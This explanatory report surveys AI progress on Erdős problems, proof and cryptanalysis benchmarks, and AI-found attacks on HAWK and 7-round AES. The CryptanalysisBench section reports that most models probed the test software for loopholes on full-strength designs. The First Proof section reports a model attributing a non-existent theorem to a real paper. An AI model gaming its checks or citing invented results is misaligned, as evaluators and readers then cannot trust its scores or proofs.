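On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, replied within the hour that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before anyone got excited.

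### Seven hundred problems and four new answers

Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. In early December 2025, its researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all of the roughly 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the failures along with the successes.

| Stage | Number |
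|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker let through | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| New, as far as anyone could tell | 4 |

So two-thirds of the answers that had passed an AI check were wrong. More surprisingly, 50 of the 63 correct answers were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. This usually happened because a technical term had more than one accepted definition and nobody had given Aletheia the site's conventions. In other cases the problem statement contained a mistake, made either on the site or by Erdős himself. For example, a strengthened form of problem 75 concerns an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours if no two linked points may share one. It should also limit how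 many points the network has, but Erdős omitted the limit in the paper from which Bloom copied the problem. Aletheia solved the version without the limit, and the idea behind that solution was already in a 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote.

Even grading the proofs involved judgement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof of problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because a crucial step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving the details. They argued but could not agree, and published a proof from a different run.

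The four new answers are full solutions to problems 652 and 1051 and partial solutions to 654 and 1040. For five of the other nine problems, Aletheia pointed to an existing solution. For the remaining four, it wrote its own proof, and people later found an older one. Searching for earlier solutions took Feng and colleagues longer than checking the proofs, which they had expected to be the hard part. They once counted nine new answers. The number fell as they searched, again when they showed the work to outside experts, and again after publication, each time because of an older paper and never because of a mathematical mistake. The July 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* still lists five new answers and eight old ones, presumably from an earlier version of the study.

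Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises, although 1051 became a paper after people generalised it. This is a modest yield for 700 attempts. But Feng and colleagues report the number of attempts, which most announcements omit, and readers can calculate from their figures that an answer the AI checker had passed had about a 2% chance of being correct, relevant and new.

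### Searching for an earlier answer

Failing to find an earlier proof is weak evidence that a result is new if the search was rushed. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price spent December 2025 giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They made more progress when they presented a problem as easier than it was. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 on Christmas morning and called it the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. DeepMind's team already knew this from Aletheia's run but had not yet published it.

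Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together later found the same one. Then someone noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test that China used to pick its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues had read Aletheia's reasoning on problems of this kind to check that it hadn't copied the old solutions. They couldn't rule out that the model had absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". Lean can't detect copying, because its kernel accepts any valid proof, whether or not it is original.

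Barreto and Price did better in January 2026 with problem 728, about when certain products of factorials divide one another. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, which mattered because Price says he can't judge such proofs himself. Other users of the site then looked for earlier work, and the write-up, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), credits them by name. Tao said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously by AI" and that the searchers had found similar results with similar proofs, but not this result.

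That description has held up, though only the answer was new, not the technique. Within days people noticed that the method was very close to one in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then wrote a short note showing that his method also solves 728. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classifies 728 as a minor open problem solved with known methods, which seems right. In May, Barreto and Price published a more significant result, a solution to problem 1196, with Tao and several other established mathematicians. The same month another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

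### The unit distance conjecture

Unlike these problems, the one that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026 was famous, which made it much easier to establish that the solution was new.

If n dots are placed on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Dots in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance on the same grid. A dot well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because a step of 3 across and 4 up also has length 5. Shrinking the grid fivefold turns these into unit distances and gives about 6n pairs. At distance 65, a dot well inside the grid has 36 neighbours, so shrinking the grid 65-fold gives about 18n pairs, although the grid has to be bigger before most dots are far enough from the edge.

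With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent is above 1 but approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The conjecture is therefore false, because the exponent for these arrangements never falls below 1+δ.

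The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős took larger and larger grids within this number system, while the model moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Will Sawin of Princeton explained that people were unlikely to try this because the obvious generalisation in any one of these systems gives the same growth as the ordinary grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another number theorist, had looked for a counterexample along related lines without success.

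This time OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. Sellke and Sawhney, who had started the literature searches of the previous October, asked Daniel Litt to read it because he knew the number theory involved. He was soon convinced. OpenAI (2026) published the result on 20 May with a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Bloom was one of the nine mathematicians who signed it.

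Timothy Gowers, one of the nine signatories, writes in the companion paper that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail, so the signatures don't amount to nine full checks. The better evidence is that the group rewrote the argument as a simpler proof of only a few pages, which someone with a first graduate course or two in algebraic number theory can follow. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought a somewhat longer proof might have been harder to verify, because fewer people would have spent time on it. Later work tested the ideas again. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, and Tao reworked the construction with as little number theory as possible in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*.

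The proven improvement becomes noticeable only when n is enormous. The short proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10^-38. Sawin raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), but even n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10^21. The true growth rate is still unknown, and the best upper bound, from 1984, is n^(4/3).

Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and Bloom's site lists 14 places where Erdős wrote about it, so an earlier disproof is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But Alon and colleagues trace the proof's crucial ideas to earlier number theorists, and others had already used the same towers of number systems to build codes and sphere packings. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work, one of several disputes over credit that such proofs have caused.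 She also believes that if someone had asked the nine a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much effort as they spent reading the proof. That can't be tested, and Tsimerman, who had tried the problem himself, warns in the same paper that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He was still relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, not proved it as he had first understood. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things, while a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

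The AI's share of the work is clearer than usual. According to the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI had been running the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not singled this one out. Its announcement omits the size of the collection and the number of wrong proofs the model gave for the other problems, so readers can't compare this result with DeepMind's 4 in 700.

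### Tao's list and the latest counts

Tao maintains a public page of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions that an AI system produced, alone or with people, from searches that found an existing solution and from formal versions of known proofs. It also records whether anyone later found earlier work. Anyone quoting a total from the page has to choose a category first. A problem can also appear in several rows, so *From Solvers to Research* counts problems and rows separately. The page lags behind new results, and its data ran only to 30 June when *From Solvers to Research* consulted it on 4 September 2026.

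Using a figure from Tao's page, Scientific American reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column since October, mostly by searching the literature. Feng and colleagues counted only new solutions that AI had found autonomously, and at about the same time their total was eight full solutions and two partial ones.

Bloom's site gives the overall totals.

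| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |

The solved column grew by 145 in nine months, compared with 111 changes from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025. This comparison slightly overstates progress in the later period, because Bloom was still adding problems, some of which may have had known solutions when he listed them. The figures also include solutions found without AI.

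The pace has not slowed since. The research group Epoch AI (2026) picked 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and 17 of them had been solved, with or without AI, by 29 October.

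## Test problems set for AI: First Proof, FrontierMath and CryptanalysisBench

The totals on Bloom's site show how many Erdős problems have been solved but not how many attempts failed, since few people report a model's failures. A list of problems fixed in advance, like the RSA numbers, shows the failures too. Such a list is harder to draw up for proofs than for factoring, because a model may have learned a published answer in training, and graders have nothing to check an attempt against when nobody knows the answer.

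### Ten encrypted answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers online or presented them in a talk. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the questions as lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger works.

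The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and set 13 February, about a week later, as the release date. Encryption kept the answers from models and their users for that week. It also let anyone with a copy of the encrypted file check later that the organisers had not changed an answer after seeing the models' output.

The secrecy had one weakness, because the organisers had tested about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI to choose the ten. They had switched off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but by their reading of the terms, Google still keeps such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. In these tests, the public models got one try at each question and struggled with many of the final ten.

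During the project, the organisers took no funding from AI companies and did no work for them. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, told Scientific American that almost all papers about people using language models come from the companies that make the models, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

OpenAI tried all ten questions with a model it was still training, and posted the attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, rates five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as having a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. Several others were still under review. OpenAI had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The organisers did not grade entries in this round, so the figure of five is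 OpenAI's own estimate.

OpenAI's staff gave the model some help. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed text between it and ChatGPT. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Judging which abandoned idea deserves another try is a good part of a mathematician's skill, though none of this help amounts to supplying a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked entrants for complete transcripts, but OpenAI published simulated examples of its exchanges with the model and conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

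Scientific American later reported that the companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models in February. Outsiders could not rerun those systems, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the people working with them.

### The organisers run the tests

In the second round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Entries had to be models that the public could use, or open harnesses built on such models. A harness is a program that calls one or more models repeatedly and has them check the work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature, the rule about public models excluded Aletheia, the Google system that had worked through the Erdős problems.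 OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter.

Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one, as the systems were identified only by code names such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A revision counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make it without a second review.

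The organisers repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems, and First Proof (2026) announced the results. The table shows the June results and the three October scores from that announcement. Anthropic and a team using a harness called MerLean also took part in October.

| Round | System | Correct (of 10) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
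| June | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 | $36 |
| October | Humanize (built on Kimi K3) | 0 | about $2,000 |

Technical problems affected some of the June scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved it. In its October announcement, First Proof credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, which is possible only if the count includes the lost problem. The Princeton team reported faults that had corrupted its run.

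In June, 22 of the 39 proofs failed, and some of the failures would have fooled a casual reader. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. For problem 5, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that exceptions are possible. The problem's whole difficulty lay in those exceptions, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved problem 5 with a new argument that proved something slightly stronger than the contributors' solution had.

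Some correct proofs did not credit their sources. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently published. Three systems solved it by adapting his paper, and two of them reused his labels without citing the paper. The referees still passed these proofs because the rules gave most weight to correctness. In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.

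The contributors to the June round had also written down in advance how new their arguments were and how hard the problems had been. This is sensible because people easily call a proof obvious once they have read it. For five of the problems, the contributors said how long the work had taken.

| Problem | Contributors' time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
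| 1 (computability theory) | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | about two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random processes) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Human effort is evidently a poor guide to how hard a problem will be for a model. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, for $11, but no system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken one mathematician a fraction of that time. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, likewise suspected that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature and not necessarily harder.

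Ten problems are also too few to measure progress precisely. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average would score from 5 to 9 on a set of ten about 92% of the time. OpenAI's rise from 5 to 7 could therefore be due to luck or an easier set, though ProofCouncil's 9 and the fall in costs make real improvement more likely. Each of the October problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition, so the next round, in January 2027, will need harder problems to distinguish the best systems.

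### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to the answers

First Proof needs about thirty mathematicians to grade a round. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in 2024, can be graded by a program because each answer is a number or formula that can be compared with the known one. Epoch AI keeps all but a few samples of its several hundred problems private so that they can be reused.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. *bruce's Shortform*, a discussion forum post, points out that Epoch AI added a line to its paper that month thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without knowing of OpenAI's involvement. Most had believed that only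 Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of problems kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI could still test any model and publish the results. In its reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. And bruce noted that the holdout set did not exist yet.

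There is no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it was verbal, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on the answers, a developer who can see the questions can pick whichever version of a model does best on them, or collect more training material in the same areas. The 25.2% was also weaker evidence than it appeared because some of the problems were only about as hard as those in school olympiads, so a model could have earned much of that score without doing research-level mathematics.

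Automatic grading also requires the questions and stored answers to be correct. A later headline about Epoch AI's work reads *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If that figure is right, many early scores need recalculating, although some of the errors may have been trivial. A program that checks only the final number also gives full marks to a model that inferred it from a pattern without proving it.

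Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved, which removes the danger of a leaked answer. Each of the 50 problems in its first set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks for an object that a program can test. Adamczewski and Bloom list three drawbacks in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Most open problems ask for a general proof and can't take this form. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the 50 have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026, it also removed two because its programs might have rejected correct answers.

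FrontierMath Erdős, the later set, uses Lean instead of these programs. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found them. A model has to prove or disprove the formal statement, and Comparator checks the result. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none.

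GPT-6 Astra also disproved the first problem on Bloom's site, which Erdős first asked about in 1931, but it spent $405, which was over the budget. The test program allowed this because it was using an estimated price, as OpenAI had not yet published the real one. Adamczewski and Bloom kept strictly to the budget, so they left this result out of the score and reported it separately. With further attempts and bigger budgets, the model solved five of the 68 problems for a total of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

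### CryptanalysisBench

An attack on a cipher is easier to check than a proof. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company used this fact to build a benchmark with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, which they released in July 2026. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes 191 tasks, each about one cryptographic design. Most of the designs are past entries in NIST competitions.

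The model gets the design's source code and documentation and has to write an attack program. A separate program picks a secret key and answers only the kinds of query that the rules allow. To score, the attack program has to succeed against new secrets without further help, so each success is a small demonstration that the attack works from start to finish. In tasks where the attacker only has to answer a yes-or-no question, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would do about once in 800 tries.

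Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the benchmark's designs. For nearly all of the other 142, they had published either no attacks or only ones too slow to run, so the benchmark includes three reduced versions of each as well as the full design. A separate challenge set contains reduced versions of well-known ciphers, such as 7-round AES, for which the best known attacks need far too much computation to run.

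| Model | Designs with known attacks (of 49) | Other designs, any version (of 142) | Other designs, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |

Between them, the models beat 14 designs at full strength, but Fluri and colleagues traced ten of these wins to bugs in the sample code, two to gaps in the written specification and only two to flaws in the design itself. A headline saying that AI broke 14 designs would therefore overstate the result sevenfold. The two flawed designs are SpoC, a lightweight cipher, and KINDI, a post-quantum system, neither of which became a standard. The flaws are real discoveries, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either before. Two models found the SpoC attack independently, and the KINDI attack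 contradicts a published proof that the system is secure.

There is no customary way to weaken many of the designs, so Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the reduced versions of these. One of the tested models therefore helped write the test. Some of its proposals introduced accidental weaknesses. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from these weaknesses, and Fluri and colleagues counted those wins separately from real cryptanalysis.

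The first column may partly measure memorization, since the attacks on those designs are published. As a control, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose published attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Several models still broke it in the easier settings, using methods other than the published attack's main one, but none broke it in the two hardest. This is decent evidence that the models can do more than recall published attacks, though it comes from only one scheme.

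The models failed mostly because they ran out of time. They usually found the right weakness but could not turn it into a working program, so the scores measure programming as well as insight. On the full-strength designs, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 did this most, while Opus 4.8 tested a real attack and then conceded.

CryptanalysisBench scores only attacks that people can run. A model that improved the best known attack on 7-round AES a hundredfold would score nothing, because the attack would still be impractical to run. Someone would have to check the written argument and the estimate of the resources the attack needs.

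### Choosing a test and reading its score

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. A useful test specifies which tools and tasks it covers, the expense, the amount of human supervision and the success rate.

Private problems stay unseen only while everyone who has them keeps them secret, and once First Proof publishes its problems, they can't serve as unseen tests again. Open problems have no known solutions to leak, but an AI's solution may still recombine published ideas.

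First Proof's encryption committed the people who set the questions to their answers in advance. Entrants can commit to their attempts by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, before the answers are released. Fixing the budget beforehand is just as important, as the $405 disproof illustrates.

Automatic grading is cheap and repeatable, and works best for cryptanalytic attacks and formal proofs. Expert grading can cover almost any kind of mathematics and catches plagiarism, but two referees may disagree, and someone has to pay for the work again with each new system.

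Scores should be reported with the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős conjectures in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. CryptanalysisBench counts a design as broken if either of two runs succeeds, which gives higher scores than a single run would. First Proof began deducting marks for wrong answers in October, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they have no proof. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system submitted no answer for several problems.

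The best way to guard against human help is for the organisers to run the system themselves and publish the logs. If a company runs its own system, it should publish the actual transcripts, including those of failed attempts.

It is hard to keep these problem sets completely independent of AI companies. First Proof began without funding and now takes unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it does not use them to pay its editors. Three of the eight people behind CryptanalysisBench work at Anthropic, which also made three of the five models. That connection gave them access to Mythos 5, while safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests of those models. Because anyone can rerun the attack programs, a company connection matters less for CryptanalysisBench than it did for FrontierMath, whose questions and answers outsiders could not see.

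A test needs some problems that today's models can solve and many that they can't. First Proof's October set was nearly too easy for the best system, and FrontierMath Erdős was so hard that four models tied at zero.

GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 First Proof questions but settled only 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, which shows that a high score on solved problems is weak evidence of ability on open ones. Part of the gap arises because the Erdős run used a pre-release version and required proofs in Lean. But First Proof's questions are also already known to be good ones with answers that fit on a few pages, and nobody can promise that about an open problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that they test only the last and best-defined stage of research.

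A low score is no safer to extrapolate from than a high one. It measures a typical attempt on a fixed budget, while announcements report the best result from an unknown number of attempts. At least 12 of the 17 Erdős conjectures solved by late October were ones GPT-6 Astra had failed to settle in any of these tests.

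## Claude's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

CryptanalysisBench gives no credit for attacks that require too much computation to run, although cryptographers publish many of them. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. The first weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, and runs in under four hours. The second, on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds, requires too much computation for anyone to run. Claude needed about a week for each, but the AES attack was much harder to check.

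### The claim about HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme from 2022. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, lists its advantages as fast signing, small signatures (555 bytes) and arithmetic that uses only whole numbers. In May 2026 it became the only lattice-based scheme among the nine in the third round of NIST's signature competition. At the time, NIST asked outsiders to look more closely at the unproved assumption behind it.

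HAWK's designers defined three sizes. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 were meant for use, and HAWK-256 was a small version for people to practise attacking. The table gives the claimed amount of work needed to recover a secret key from a public key. The HAWK-256 figures come from Anthropic's summary, and the others come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* by Straznickas and Weis.

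| Version | Purpose | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | real use | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | real use | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

The first row uses a different unit from the other two. At a billion operations a second, a single processor core would finish 2^38 operations in less than five minutes, but the real attack takes hours on a 96-core server. The 2^38 comes from a simplified formula that leaves out most of the practical overhead. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, noticed that the paper's cost table has 2^62, not 2^64. In the unit used for the larger sizes, the most demanding step for HAWK-256 fell from 2^74 to 2^52. By either measure, the work fell by a factor of millions.

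Anthropic also wrote that the attack effectively cuts HAWK's key strength in half. The drop from 150 to 108 is well under half, but those totals are cautious. They assume the largest number of computationally demanding steps that the new attack could need and the smallest number that the old one could. Straznickas and Weis give less cautious estimates of 2^80.8 for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, which do come to about half. All these totals leave out the work of moving data through memory, so they are better for comparing the two attacks than for predicting how much work either would take.

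### Running the attack and checking the proof

Straznickas and Weis released a program that carries out the whole attack on HAWK-256. It takes a public key, finds a secret key that works with it, signs a message and checks the signature with HAWK's official software. The secret key it finds isn't identical to the owner's, but a forger can sign with it just as well. The expected running time is 3 hours and 42 minutes.

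The program comes with two public keys that Straznickas and Weis had already attacked successfully. Recovering those two secret keys would prove little alone, since whoever generates a key can know its secret. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program also accepts fresh HAWK-256 keys, so anyone with a big enough server can test it on a key they generated. The older attack was not a realistic alternative at this size, since it would have taken about 1,800 years on the same server if the ratio between 2^74 and 2^52 is about right.

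The program does not accept any other size. Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on smaller test versions, and the running time rose steeply with size. Size 64 took 19 seconds on one core, and size 128 took 8.6 minutes, or 27 times as long. HAWK-256 took up to 2,500 times as much computing as size 128. They did not attempt HAWK-512, so the evidence for the two versions meant for use is a written proof and an estimate of the computing required, which someone had to check by reading.

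HAWK's designers, who had good reason to hope the attack was wrong, checked it after Anthropic sent it to them in June. Straznickas and Weis credit the HAWK team, and Thomas Pornin by name, with reviewing the paper. The designers later confirmed the attack's effect on the amount of computation needed to recover a key.

Daniel Apon, who helped refute Simon's algorithm two weeks later, replied to the announcement on NIST's public forum that he had independently checked the result and found it correct. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, he replied about five hours after the post. Apon was vouching for the mathematics. Neither Ivezic nor Qtonic Quantum mentions him running the program, and five hours would have left little time for it.

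Nobody seems to have published a full independent rerun. The Hacker News found none on 29 July, and could not tell whether the designers had run the program, read the proof or both. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) also found none as of 8 August. By then the designers had given up on HAWK, so few people had a reason to spend server time on it. The missing rerun would be much more worrying if the designers had disputed the attack. Since they did not, the main consequence is that we have only Anthropic's word for the running time and the success rate.

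### Seventeen hours and at least four weeks

The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, about 17 hours after the forum post, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now marks it as withdrawn. The designers had received the attack at least four weeks before the announcement, so the quick withdrawal does not mean that experts checked a difficult attack overnight.

Both versions meant for use remained impractical to break. The designers explained that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. The estimated work to break HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 operations, which cleared NIST's minimum of about 2^143, to 2^108, which is about 34 billion times too low. HAWK-1024 still clears the minimum, though only narrowly on the less cautious estimate of 2^146.5. But users would have had little reason to choose it, because its public key and signature together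 are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, a version of the existing standard, as a participant in the forum thread had already pointed out.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people responsible for a system about a flaw before telling the public. With ordinary software, this gives them time to write a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so here it mostly improved the quality of the result. HAWK's designers reviewed the result before it was announced and helped to credit earlier work properly, which Straznickas and Weis say is harder when an AI has assisted.

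The delay disadvantaged other researchers, who went on studying HAWK without knowing what its designers knew. On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* an attack that would recover the secret key in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions about numbers were true. This would have been far worse for HAWK than Claude's attack, which still takes exponential time. They had not tested the assumptions and said plainly that they did not claim to have broken HAWK.

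Saarinen tested the paper's assumptions over 48 hours, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and perhaps a few hundred prompts. The relevant step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at size 8 and failed in all 51 trials at size 16. The size 16 result is weak evidence, because even at the size 8 success rate, all 51 trials would fail about 70% of the time. A better reason for doubt was that the number of attempts was supposed to grow roughly eightfold when the size doubled, but a quantity closely tied to it grew about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the finding on 5 July. Cong Ling, one of the paper's four authors, later acknowledged on the forum that one of the assumptions was invalid.

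Ling's message, posted the day after the withdrawal, said that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He had some grounds for saying so, because people using AI had overtaken his group twice in a month. A third piece of AI work on HAWK came to light in the same thread. In a draft dated 17 July, Hengyi Luo reported an attack that GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. The attack was weaker than Claude's and took a different mathematical approach, and the HAWK team was still verifying it when Ivezic wrote. If it is confirmed, Anthropic's result is less likely to have been a lucky run or a company's exaggeration.

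### SIKE in 2022

Two academics had broken a NIST candidate in much the same way four years earlier, more thoroughly and without AI. SIKE, a system for agreeing on keys, had reached the fourth round of NIST's main post-quantum competition in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a method for recovering its keys. SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour* reports that the attack needed only one ordinary PC.

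The hour-long attack was on a version of SIKE that its designers had proposed for real use. Castryck and Decru's program also solved two smaller instances for which Microsoft had offered cash prizes, taking about four and six minutes. These were easier than the real system, but they were better tests than keys Castryck and Decru had generated themselves, because Microsoft had published them in advance.

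Other people ran the attack right away. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), another expert soon adjusted it to break the low-security version in ten minutes and the high-security version in a couple of hours. Making the program six times faster required running it, so the improvement was also an independent rerun. The attack on HAWK has had no comparable rerun. It needs a large server and is feasible only against the practice size.

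Saarinen's talk describes a more recent case similar to Microsoft's prizes. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest to break small versions of McEliece, a post-quantum system based on error-correcting codes. The highest-numbered challenge anyone solved by the deadline was TII-83. In 2026 Saarinen, working with AI, recovered the secret keys for five harder-looking challenges, up to TII-252. Three took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. Saarinen published the keys, and the contest's official scripts confirm them.

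For an outsider, this is better evidence than the HAWK recoveries, because someone else chose the challenges years earlier and checking a key doesn't require a server. It is also easy to exaggerate, because the label TII-252 refers to the 2^252 steps that a crude search would need, not the number that a cleverer attack would need. Saarinen's method works only for particular settings, and the version of McEliece that is now an international standard uses different ones.

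### An attack on AES that nobody can run

Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes an attack that works only if the key's owner encrypts 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. A million machines, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, would need about 1.3 billion years to encrypt that many.

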